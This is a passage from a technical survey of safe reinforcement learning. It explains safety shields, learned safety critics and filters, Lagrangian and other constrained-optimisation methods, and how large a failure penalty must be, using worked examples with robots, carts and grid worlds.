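Jansen and colleagues compute F\* by model checking, a method that calculates exact probabilities from a model of the environment. They first observe the other moving agents and estimate the probability of each move those agents can make. The model needs to include only what matters for safety, so in the arcade game Pac-Man, for example, it can leave out which pellets have been eaten. This made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full ones. In Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse with service robots, agents with the shield had fewer violations and learned in far fewer episodes than agents without it.

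#### Acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk

Neither type of threshold limits the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot has to take ten steps, and can take each one carefully, with a 0.01 risk of falling, or in a hurry, with a 0.02 risk. The designer wants a total risk of at most 0.15. If the robot hurries the first step and is careful afterwards, its total risk is about 0.105, so the hurried step passes. Hurrying also passes at every later step, but a robot that hurries all ten steps falls with probability of about 0.18. The relative rule with δ = 0.5 also allows every hurried step.

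This happens because F\* assumes the safest behaviour after each step, and the filter never checks whether the agent actually behaved that way.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor, each with a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a fall, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors falls half the time, which is acceptable. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy therefore has to allow both shortcuts, but this also allows a policy that takes both and always falls. The shield can't distinguish these policies because its decisions depend only on which corridor the robot is in.

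Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that track the run so far. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour elsewhere and adds up the extra risk the agent has taken. Once that total exceeds the limit, the shield permits only the safest actions. In their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour elsewhere, and in practice it allowed no more than a shield that tolerates no added risk. A third design starts out strict and permits more as it processes records of the actions agents propose, without ever exceeding the limit on total risk. It was much more permissive than the other safe shields, but it can need many records. All of these shields require a model of the environment, which a learned critic is meant to make unnecessary.

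### Capping how often the agent takes an action

A filter can also limit how often an agent takes a risky action instead of forbidding it. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues developed this idea in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for agents that explore at random among many irrecoverable states, which they call dead ends. If the reward is also far away, such an agent hardly ever reaches it. They call this the bridge effect, because a random walker on a long, narrow bridge will almost always fall off before crossing.

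Their rule caps the probability of each action at its achievable safety:

π(a | s) ≤ S\*(s, a)

An action that always leads to failure gets a probability of 0, and one that fails 90% of the time gets at most 0.1. In the ledge example, the robot in A may take the ledge at most 72% of the time. The cap applies to any exploration policy. The agent learns S\* as an extra value function alongside the one for reward. Fatemi and colleagues tested a capped random walk on problems that included *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with distant rewards and many ways to die.

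The cap makes exploration more efficient, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In C, it limits the careful step to 80%, so the robot has to hurry at least 20% of the time even though the careful step is safer. And if every action in a state is very dangerous, the caps can add up to less than 1, and then no policy can satisfy them all.

Errors in the learned values weaken the rule further. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) gives an example in a small grid world where exact values would perfectly separate dead ends from all other states. The researchers stopped training before the values had fully converged, and the same thresholds then missed some dead ends and flagged a state that wasn't one.

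### A filter learned by ordinary Q-learning

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* trains a filter with standard reinforcement learning software by giving a second agent a special reward for safety. Each safe step earns between 0 and 1, with more for states further from danger. Entering a failure state at time step t costs

1 / (γ^t · (1 − γ))

The factor γ^t cancels the discount. Discounting would shrink a fixed penalty when the failure is far away, so the rewards collected on the way could outweigh it. With this formula, the penalty always outweighs those rewards, so the exact value is positive in every state from which the agent can stay safe and negative in every irrecoverable state. The filter uses handover with a threshold of 0, and the backup action is the one with the highest safety value.

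In theory, the method removes the optimistic bias of discounting, but the penalties become enormous. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a failure is 273 at step 100 and about 2.3 million at step 1,000. A neural network can hardly fit values that vary so much, and the paper limits the length of each run to keep the penalty bounded.

The learned boundary was inexact. In one simulation, a car moving at constant speed had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle. After a search, the researchers set the threshold to 67 instead of 0. With this threshold, the filtered policy completed every test run safely and had an average return of 7.1, compared with 2.8 for a constrained method and −2.1 for a policy trained with a large penalty. A less cautious method earned 13.4 but was safe in only 86% of runs. The filter also worked with four policies it had not trained alongside, keeping three of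 them safe in all runs, including one that acted at random, and the fourth safe in 98.8%.

In the hardware test, the filter had to keep a soft silicone limb from bending more than 30 degrees. The training simulator was typically off by about 15 degrees. The filter kept the real limb within bounds only after the researchers raised the threshold to 90, which made it very conservative. They also warn that a filter trained separately from the task can bring the agent to a standstill when safety and the task conflict.

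### Limiting how fast safety may fall

Handover does nothing until the estimate crosses the threshold and then takes over completely. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, intervene earlier and more gently. Their critic estimates the safety value V(s), and a second network estimates how fast each action would change it. The filter then solves

minimise ‖a − a_task‖² subject to (rate of change of V under a) ≥ −k · V(s)

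so safety may fall quickly while there is plenty of it, but only slowly near the boundary. With k = 0.5 per second, a robot with a safety value of 2 metres may lose it at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.2 metres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. A larger k gives the task policy more freedom and leaves the braking until later.

For machines whose controls enter the equations of motion linearly, the filter chooses an action by solving a quadratic program, a standard problem that a computer can solve at every step. If no action satisfies the constraint, the filter takes the one that raises safety fastest. In a million calls after training, this never happened on three of the test systems and happened in 0.23% of calls on a simulated hopping robot. Kim and Kim also weaken the discount during training, from about 0.90 per step to 0.9999, to speed up early learning and reduce optimism at the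 end.

Tests of the filter used the hopping robot and a cart balancing two linked poles, with rewards that encouraged risky movement. Agents with the filter failed far less often during training and reached higher rewards sooner than agents trained with PPO alone or with two other safety methods. A variant used the same critic but intervened only when the estimated value dropped below 0.2, and then with full force. It did badly on these unstable machines, which an abrupt correction can throw off balance.

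Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, apply a similar idea to probabilities. Let F(s) be the current policy's failure probability and α the tolerance. Their rule limits how much an action may add:

F(s, a) − F(s) ≤ f(α − F(s))

where f is a concave function that never exceeds its argument. Below the tolerance the agent may take on more risk, and above it each action has to reduce the risk. In tests on real robots, the method raised the success rate by 30% and cut violations by 65%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as a relaxation, but because f(α − F(s)) is at most α − F(s), any action that satisfies it also satisfies F(s, a) ≤ α. With exact estimates it would therefore be at least as strict as an absolute threshold. The improvement probably comes from other parts of the method, such as its faster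 way of correcting actions.

#### A critic that looks half a second ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) design a filter for walking robots, which often fall several steps after the mistake that caused the fall. They label a state in the recorded runs as safe if the robot doesn't fall within the next H steps, and train several critics to predict this label. They store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of each training batch from each store, so that the critics can still identify unsafe states once failures become rare. At each step, the filter relies on the more pessimistic critics.

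The constraint again limits how fast predicted safety may fall. Ju and colleagues approximate it as linear in the action, aᵀu ≥ c, where u is the action and a now stands for the direction in which safety rises fastest. The nearest acceptable action then has an exact formula:

u = u_task + a · max(0, c − aᵀu_task) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Here σ measures how much the critics disagree, and λ sets how strictly the filter enforces the constraint. Suppose the action is a single throttle setting, the task policy proposes 1, a is −2, and c is −1, so the throttle must not exceed 0.5. If the critics agree, σ is 0 and the formula gives 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, as required. If σ²/λ is 4, it gives 1 − 2 × 1/8 = 0.75, which violates the constraint.

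The filter thus corrects less when the critics disagree more. This prevents large changes based on unreliable estimates, but in the run that Ju and colleagues show in detail, the critics disagreed most just as predicted safety dropped sharply. The pessimistic averaging has the opposite effect, pushing the filter to correct more when the critics disagree, and the filter still intervened at those moments.

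The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, trained on flat ground and tested on both flat and uneven ground, with random errors in its actions or sudden pushes. Ordinary PPO almost always failed once action errors became frequent. A filter based on a one-step constraint helped, and the new method had the highest success rate throughout. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the critics were harder to train and too cautious, and the robot performed worse, especially under stronger pushes. A short horizon is also risky, because a state is labelled safe even if a fall is certain 26 steps later. The robot has not been tested outside simulation.

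### Does filtering reduce performance?

Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how well an agent can learn its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. They define a perfect filter as one that passes every action that is certain to keep the agent in the safe set, and replaces every other action with one that does. Their theorem has three parts:

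- An agent that learns behind a perfect filter never fails, whatever algorithm it uses.
- Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter.
- A policy that is within ε of the best possible return behind the filter is, when run with the same filter, within ε of the best return of any safe policy.

The filter replaces every unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one, so no policy can fail. It leaves safe actions unchanged, so every safe policy is still available. The best return achievable with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. Standard convergence results still apply because the filter is part of the environment from the agent's perspective.

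The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The strongest assumption is that a perfect filter exists. "Safe" here means a failure probability of exactly zero. In the ledge example, the theorem therefore covers A, where the filter would permit only the path, but not C. If every state carries some unavoidable risk, the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also compares the agent only with other safe policies, so if the highest reward requires some risk, the filter will still keep the agent from earning it.

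Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car from *Safety-Gymnasium*. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They compared two filters that used the same kind of learned backup policy. One relied on the critic's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped safely.

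The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter that trusted the critic had some, but fewer than standard SAC or the constrained method CPO. Agents trained with either filter reached a final return at least as high as those of SAC and CPO. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return, probably because it lost no time to crashes. But the SAC agent's episodes ended at the first violation, so it also had a strong reason to drive safely. The experiment shows that filtering did not reduce return compared with other cautious agents on two tasks with a car that can always stop.

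#### Jerky control and lost learning signals

Earlier control engineering studies, cited by Oh and colleagues, reported that filters can cause "chattering". A policy trained without the filter steers towards the boundary, the filter steers it away, and the policy immediately steers back. Training with the filter in place can teach the policy a smoother approach, but only if the jerks reduce its reward. A simulated return will not include long-term damage, such as a gearbox wearing out after a month of jerks. Kim and Kim's results also suggest that abrupt intervention can cause failures on machines that are hard to balance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their critic was learned and therefore imperfect.

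A filter can also make learning harder by mapping many proposed actions to the same executed action. For the cart at 7 metres, it turns both "speed up" and "hold" into "slow down". All three proposals then have the same result, so the agent has no reason to prefer "slow down", the one that was already safe. By the theorem, this does not affect the best achievable return. But an actor with continuous actions learns from how the outcome changes as its action changes, and among blocked actions the outcome may not change at all. Ju and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the algorithm updates the policy using its proposed actions although the robot carried out different ones. They add a term to the training loss that pulls the policy's proposals towards the filter's output, but their reported ablation varies only the horizon, so it does not measure the term's effect.

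An agent trained this way can also come to depend on its filter, as Yun and colleagues' drone did. The drone flew less accurately when it got its filter only after training, which supports Oh and colleagues' advice to use the same filter during and after training.

The theorem establishes what an agent can achieve with a perfect filter. The objections concern how easily the agent can learn to achieve it, and what happens with the filters people can build. Of these filters, an overcautious one does the most lasting harm to performance. It rules out some safe policies, and if the best policy is among them, training cannot recover the lost reward. The soft limb, with its threshold of 90, is probably an example.

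### What an optimistic critic does to a last-moment filter

A filter that interferes as little as possible must wait until the last moment at which the backup policy can still prevent a failure, so a critic that overestimates safety can cause one. Suppose the critic overestimates the cart's brakes and rates holding speed at 7 metres as safe. One second later the filter detects the danger and brakes fully, but the cart can no longer stop in time. If the critic had underestimated the brakes by the same amount, the cart would only have braked too early.

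Training the task policy can make the agent encounter the critic's optimistic errors more often than it would by chance. If the reward is higher near the boundary of the safe region, the agent learns to go where the filter is too permissive, because it can get rewards there that an accurate filter would have prevented.

Limiting how fast safety may fall slows the approach to danger and gives the agent more time, but if the critic is wrong, the filter still uses a misplaced boundary. For example, Kim and Kim's rule could be applied with k = 0.5, a true safety value that starts at 2 metres, and a critic that always overestimates it by half a metre. If the task policy keeps pushing towards danger as fast as the filter allows, the true value reaches zero after 3.2 seconds. With an accurate critic, it would approach zero but never reach it.

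The simplest remedy is to add a margin by raising the threshold until the filter is safe in tests, as with the soft limb, although the filter will then also block some safe actions. The necessary margin depends on the critic's largest errors near the boundary, which are hard to measure without causing failures. The other remedy is to simulate the backup policy before accepting an action, as Yun and colleagues' filter and Oh and colleagues' second filter do. This requires an accurate simulation that is fast enough to run before every action.

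## Building the critic into the agent's objective

A safety filter corrects an action only after the policy has proposed it, and it works badly when the proposed action is far from any safe one. If the policy itself learns to avoid danger, the filter has less to correct. Designers can teach the policy to do this by adding the critic's estimate to the objective, the quantity the policy is trained to maximise.

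### A price on danger

The usual way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which charges the agent a price λ for danger. Let R(π) be a policy's expected return, F(π) its failure probability according to the critic, and d the failure probability that the designer allows. Training looks for the solution of

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of R(π) − λ · (F(π) − d)

The actor learns to prefer actions with a high Q(s, a) − λ · F(s, a). After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

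λ ← max(0, λ + η · (F(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance.

The price can also swing back and forth without settling. Take the robot in state C on the ledge, where the careful step fails with probability 0.2 and the hurried step with probability 0.5. Suppose the careful step earns a reward of 1 and the hurried step 1.6, the budget is 0.3, and η is 1. The hurried step is worth more at any price below 2, and the careful step at any price above 2. If the price starts at 1.95 and the robot always takes the step that is worth more, training goes like this:

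| Round | Price | Step taken | Failure probability | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | Hurried | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 2.15 | Careful | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 2.05 | Careful | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Round 4 starts with the penalty weight at 1.95 again. The average failure probability is exactly 0.3, but one policy in three is far over budget, and an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment gets that policy. The robot could meet the budget in every round by hurrying a third of the time. But when the penalty weight is 2, both steps are worth 0.6, so the objective doesn't favor hurrying a third of the time over always hurrying.

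Neural networks change more gradually than this robot, but they add a delay. After the policy becomes safer, the penalty weight keeps rising until the critic's estimates catch up. In their 2023 paper on feasible policy iteration, Yang and colleagues attribute the swings to the method itself, which guarantees a good policy only at the end of training. The method is also slow in theory, because each new penalty weight creates a new learning problem. Techniques from control engineering dampen the swings but don't guarantee that the intermediate policies are safe.

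### Where no policy can comply

The penalty weight has a worse problem in states where the agent can't reach the required safety. If the required safety is 0.95, even the careful step in C falls short by 0.15, so the weight rises by at least 0.15 in every round and never stops. The careful step becomes the better choice once the weight passes 2. Raising the weight further, even to 100, doesn't make the robot safer, because it already takes the careful step, which fails one time in five.

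The rising penalty per unit of risk also harms the agent's decisions in other states. Suppose an action in another state earns 1 more than its alternative and adds 0.01 to the risk, which the budget allows. If the same penalty applies there, the agent gives up this action once the penalty passes 100. Some methods use a neural network to set a separate penalty for each state, but because one network produces all the penalties, a penalty that keeps rising in one state can also raise the penalties in similar states.

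With a budget of zero, the Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because failure probabilities and costs can't be negative and so F(π) − d is never below zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation* tested *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which sets its multipliers with a network, using a budget of zero on two Safety Gym tasks. *Feasible Actor-Critic*'s average multiplier grew to as much as nine times that of the method the paper proposes, and its agent earned little reward. In a separate test, a Lagrangian version of PPO with a zero budget had few violations and a reward close to zero.

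Methods that enforce the budget at every update, such as CPO, can also reach a point where no available policy meets it. This happens mostly early in training, when the policy is still close to random. CPO then ignores reward and only reduces cost until the policy is back within budget. Yang and colleagues blame this for slow learning and excessive caution.

### Feasible policy iteration

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is to stop asking for the impossible. Their agent maximises reward where it can already stay safe, and safety everywhere else. The theory assumes a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions. Each round has three steps:

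1. Compute the current policy's return from every state.
2. Find the policy's safe region, which contains every state from which this policy never fails. These are the states where γ^N, the constraint decay function described earlier, is zero.
3. Improve the policy. Inside the region, choose the action with the highest return among those that lead to another state in the region. Outside it, choose the action that makes γ^N as small as possible, which means the one that delays failure longest.

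Suppose the cart's first policy holds its speed until the wall is at most 3 metres away and then brakes fully. From 7 metres at 4 metres per second, this policy crashes in the second step, so the state is outside its region even though braking at once would have been safe. If the cart brakes first and then follows the old policy, it crashes in the third step, while the other two actions still lead to a crash in the second, so the update picks braking. In the same round, it also picks braking at 4 metres and 3 metres per second, because the old policy can stop the cart from the next state. With both changes, the cart stops a metre short of the wall, and both states join the region.

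Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks from one round to the next and that the return from states inside it never decreases. The largest error in γ^N shrinks by at least a factor of γ each round, so after k rounds the policy survives at least k steps from every state in the true safe set. The return converges at the same rate to the best possible within the first policy's region, and the same argument applies to the region of any later policy.

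With neural networks these guarantees no longer hold exactly. The practical version treats an action as safe if the network's estimate G of the discounted danger is below 0.1. For such actions the actor maximises

Q(s, a) + (1/t) · log(0.1 − G(s, a))

plus the usual bonus for randomness. The logarithm falls without limit as G approaches 0.1, so it acts as a wall at the edge of the region. The weight t grows during training, which makes the wall steeper and lets the policy come closer to it. For the remaining actions, the actor only reduces G.

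The paper compares this version with several others on four control tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of starting states from which the policy broke the constraint, then a return score, where 0 matches a near-optimal planner and −1 matches a random policy.

| Task | Feasible policy iteration | SAC with a price | PPO with a price | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 0 / −0.01 | 0 / −0.20 | 2.8 / −1.54 | 4.2 / 0.17 |
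| Keeping in lane | 0 / −0.25 | 0 / −0.22 | 8.7 / −0.36 | 100 / −17.56 |
| Pendulum | 0 / −0.10 | 0 / −0.59 | 2.9 / −0.62 | 0 / −0.04 |
| Drone on a circle | 0 / −0.03 | 8.9 / −5.81 | 100 / −94.34 | 0 / −0.06 |

The most informative comparison is with the version of SAC that uses an adjustable penalty for danger, since both methods build on SAC. The penalty-based method was about as safe as Yang and colleagues' method on the first three tasks but failed on the drone task. Each figure averages only three training runs. On four small grid worlds, where tables replaced the networks, the penalty-based method converged more slowly and fluctuated widely. Yang and colleagues explain that their method drops an unsafe action as soon as the critic identifies it, while a penalty has to increase until it outweighs the reward.

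### RESPO: weighing reward by the chance of staying safe

The division into an inside and an outside works when failure is either avoidable or certain. The robot in C is in neither position, because its best policy survives 80% of the time. *Iterative Reachability Estimation* therefore replaces the boundary with a weight. Its method is called RESPO, short for Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization. Let p(s) be the estimated probability that the safest policy will commit a violation from state s, V(s) the expected return, and V_c(s) the expected discounted cost. The agent maximises

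(1 − p(s)) · [V(s) − λ · V_c(s)] − p(s) · V_c(s)

When p is 0, this is the Lagrangian method with a budget of zero, and when p is 1, the reward term disappears and the agent only reduces cost. For values in between, dividing by 1 − p shows that the agent weights cost by λ + p/(1 − p) relative to reward. The added weight, p/(1 − p), is 0.25 in C, where p is 0.2, and would be 9 in a state where p is 0.9.

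The method multiplies each state's contribution to λ by 1 − p, so hopeless states no longer raise λ, but states like C still do. The budget is zero, so with exact estimates λ can never fall, and C keeps adding to it at 80% of the full rate. In practice, the method relies on a maximum value for λ and a learning rate that shrinks to zero.

p has to describe the safest policy, but the agent learns it from its current one. RESPO therefore uses four learning speeds. The critics for reward and cost are updated fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally the weight on the safety penalty. If p changes too fast, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one. If it changes too slowly, the penalty weight grows uncontrollably before p has identified the states where no policy can stay safe. Updating p ten times faster or slower cut the reward roughly in half, and a further factor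 of ten reduced it almost to zero.

The paper proves that this scheme converges to a locally optimal policy in finite environments. The proof requires each learning rate to become negligible compared with the next faster one. In the experiments, the rates started at 0.001, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00005 and shrank in proportion to one another, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

Tests on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each, compared RESPO with seven safe-learning methods. On a running task, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safe methods. In a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, another method, RCRL, earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.

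RCRL also treats the inside and outside of the safe set differently, but outside it minimises the worst single violation instead of the total cost. In a small experiment, a moving point had to keep its position and speed within limits, and each step outside them had a cost of 1. Once a violation was unavoidable, the worst violation would be 1 whether or not the point returned, so returning could not improve the RCRL agent's objective, and it stayed outside. The RESPO agent's objective counted every step outside, and it returned. When the researchers gave RCRL their estimate of p but kept its worst-violation measure, it still had very high costs, which suggests that much of RESPO's benefit comes from using the total cost.

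### The joint Bellman operator: safety as a cap on reward

RESPO still adds reward and cost together, so a large enough reward can outweigh a cost until the price catches up. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, take the lower of the two instead. Let l(s) be the safety margin and Y(s, a) the safety value of an action under the agent's current policy, learned with the discounted equation for margins. Without disturbances, the joint value J satisfies

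J(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r(s, a), l(s) } + γ · min{ r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of J(s′, a′)], Y(s, a) }

The first term covers the case where the run ends now. In the second term, the action's value is its reward plus the value of what follows, capped at its safety value. The full version adds an opponent that picks the worst disturbance after seeing the action.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a shortcut has a total reward of 50 but a safety value of −3. If we leave out the small first term, its joint value is 0.99 × (−3), or about −3. A detour with a reward of 20 and a safety value of 40 has a joint value of about 20, so the agent would take the detour however large the shortcut's reward was.

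The cap can also distort the choice between two safe actions. An action with a reward of 50 and a safety value of 30 gets about 30, and loses to one with a reward of 35 and a safety value of 40. The remedy is to multiply all margins by a large factor K. With K = 10 the caps become 300 and 400, so they no longer matter, while the shortcut's −3 becomes −30. In the theory, K has to be at least

(2 − γ) · r_max / ((1 − γ) · δ)

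where rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and δ is the lowest unscaled safety value that any of the safe policies under consideration reaches in the safe set. For r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, K must be at least 101 if δ is 1 metre and 10,100 if δ is a centimetre. If δ is zero, no finite K is enough, though under a further condition the lost reward tends to zero as K grows.

#### Two learning speeds

The cap depends on what the agent will actually do. If the robot would hurry in C, the cap on the ledge reflects that, so the agent can't count on careful behaviour that won't happen. But this also makes the two values depend on each other, since J determines the policy, the policy determines Y, and Y determines J. A tiny change in J can change which action is best and make Y jump.

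The update for Y is a contraction when the policy is held fixed, and the update for J is a contraction when Y is held fixed, but the combined update may not be one. Rao and colleagues therefore make Y learn much faster than J, so that the safety value adjusts to the current policy before the policy changes much.

#### What the proofs cover

The proofs assume finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, with values stored in a table. An action is safe if it keeps the agent in the safe set whatever the disturbance. In a safe configuration, J is at least zero for every safe action, and for every other action it is clearly negative under at least one disturbance. An agent with these values always prefers a safe action. Rao and colleagues prove that once the values are close enough to a safe configuration, the idealised learning process stays close and approaches it exponentially. If K is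 large enough and δ is above zero, the agent also reaches the highest return any safe policy can achieve.

The theorems don't show that training gets close to a safe configuration in the first place. They also assume that the safety critic gives a clearly negative value to every action that could take the agent out of the safe set. This is a strong requirement because a discounted critic can rate a state as safe when failure is certain but distant. The equation for Y also averages over next states, so an action with a 1% chance of disaster can still have a positive value.

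#### Results

For continuous control, Rao and colleagues approximate both values with neural networks and call the method JointSAC. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks in which a trained adversary disturbed the robot, with five training runs and 300 test runs for each task. The table lists reward, then cost, for five of the tasks.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with a price | SAC with a price |
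|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,238 / 0.00 | 1,152 / 0.00 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

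JointSAC's highest average cost on any task was 0.03, on the hopper. JointSAC earned more reward than the filter on ten of the 11 tasks and about the same on the other. This doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, which covers only perfect filters. The Lagrangian methods had a cost budget of zero, which means their penalty multiplier could only rise, so they may have done worse than they would with a small positive budget.

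Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee does not hold with the networks. A very large K can also make training unstable, so they use trial and error to find the highest value that keeps it stable.

### How large a penalty has to be

All these methods separate reward from safety at some stage. The simplest alternative is to include a fixed penalty for failure in the reward. Three papers work out how large this penalty must be for the policy that maximises reward to be safe.

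Thomas and colleagues compare the best case after a mistake with the worst case without one. An agent that makes a mistake receives at most r_max per step for H steps, then a penalty of C at every step forever. An agent that stays safe receives at least r_min per step. The safe agent's total is higher if C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max, the condition stated near the start. Because the penalty repeats at every step, its discounted total from the moment of failure is C/(1 − γ).

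The Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization algorithm recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. After each real run, it retrains several models of the environment, simulates short runs of H steps from recorded states, and trains the critic and the actor on real and simulated steps together. The critic can therefore learn about a fall that has happened only in those simulations. In tests on four simulated robots, the algorithm earned competitive rewards with far fewer violations than several methods that don't use a model.

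The researchers set H to 10 in all experiments. If a fall can take 50 steps to happen, this makes the penalty too small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a penalty of C = 0.11 for 10 steps and 0.65 for 50.

A single payment at the moment of failure is the subject of Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*. For deterministic systems with separate time steps, they prove that any penalty above the following value makes every reward-maximising policy safe:

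p\* = [ R · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low ] / γ^T

- T is the longest time to failure from any state outside the safe set.
- R is the highest reward in those states.
- R_out is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead to a safe state, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does.
- V_low is the lowest value, over all safe states, of the best return a safe policy can earn there.

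When the penalty is above p\*, the best policy never incurs it, so in theory a larger penalty changes nothing. The policy also earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

As an example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and V_low is 0 because no safe policy earns anything from one of the safe states. If failure comes at most 10 steps after the mistake, the total penalty is 10.6 by Thomas and colleagues' formula and 11.6 by Massiani and colleagues'. At 100 steps, the totals are 173.2 and 174.2. The difference is always 1 because the second formula includes one last reward that the agent collects in the failure state.

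The second formula can also give a much smaller penalty. If a safe policy can earn at least 30 from every safe state, the penalty for 100 steps drops from 174 to 93. For 10 steps, no penalty is needed, because the agent already loses more future reward by failing than it could gain. Agents that discount future reward more heavily need far larger penalties. With V_low at 0, γ = 0.9 and failure 100 steps away, both formulas give a penalty of about 376,000.

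Neither formula helps when the designer wants to allow a little risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either wait for no reward or jump, which earns a reward of 1 but leads to failure. The rules allow it to jump 10% of the time. The best policy always jumps if the penalty is below 10 and never jumps if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so every mixture of them is equally good. The robot in C faced the same tie at a penalty of 2.

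#### ROSARL: penalties when outcomes are random

When outcomes are random, the best policy may still fail sometimes, so the aim becomes the lowest possible failure probability, or achievable safety. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks without discounting in which every run ends either at a goal or in a failure. Their Minmax penalty has the size

(r_max − r_min) · D/k

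unless the lowest ordinary reward is already a harsher punishment. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability k measures how much the agent's choices matter. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference, over all states, in their probability of ending safely. Then k is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

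In the paper's example, each ordinary step costs 1. From the start, one action leads towards a goal two steps away and the other straight into failure, but with probability q the agent gets the opposite of what it chose. Once on the way to the goal, it also stays where it is with probability q at each step. Comparing the returns of the two possible policies directly gives the penalty that the agent really needs:

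| q | D | k | Minmax penalty | Penalty really needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11 |

The Minmax penalty is enough in every row. The paper also claims that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy, but this is true only in the first row.

For the earlier problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the Minmax penalty is 200 if runs can last 200 steps and the task is deterministic, even if failure always follows a mistake within 10 steps. ROSARL doesn't use the time to failure, so its penalty is larger than those from the other two formulas when failures come quickly. But it covers random outcomes and doesn't require an estimate of that time.

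An agent can't easily measure D or k, so the practical algorithm sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values its critic has predicted. This treats k as 1, but accidents lower the critic's predictions and so increase the penalty. In a small grid world with lava, the learned penalty grew as the agent's movements became more random. The same experiments showed that a large penalty slows learning.

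Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their method with CPO and a Lagrangian method on a hard version of a Safety Gym navigation task, where any collision ended the episode. Both of the other methods had a collision limit of zero. Over ten training runs, the agent with the learned penalty failed far less often than the others and still reached the goal. It earned less reward, partly because it took long detours around the hazards. The method applies only to failures that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad.

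## Giving the danger estimate to the agent or to a human as information

A designer can show the danger estimate to a person who can step in, or add it to the agent's observations so that the policy learns how much weight to give it. Filters and penalties instead fix in advance how the estimate affects the agent's behaviour.

### Danger as an extra observation

Heavy penalties for early failures can stop an agent from exploring. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a grid world where an agent must cross an island to a goal without stepping into water. A standard Q-learning agent learned low values for every square and moved back and forth near the start until time ran out. When the agent's observations also included the distance to the nearest water, the same algorithm gave low values mainly to risky squares, kept exploring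 and learned to reach the goal.

In most tasks nobody can supply such a distance, so their method, SRPL, learns a substitute. After each run, it labels every state with the number of steps until the agent reached an unsafe state. If the run had none, every state gets the maximum label, H. A neural network learns to predict the probability of each label by minimising

loss = −log p(label | s)

H is 80 steps in the navigation tasks and 40 in the others. The network groups the steps into bins of four, so it outputs a histogram of 20 or 10 numbers, which the policy receives along with its usual observation. A single failure probability would leave out the timing, which matters because a 30% risk of falling at the next step calls for a different action from a 30% risk of falling 30 steps later.

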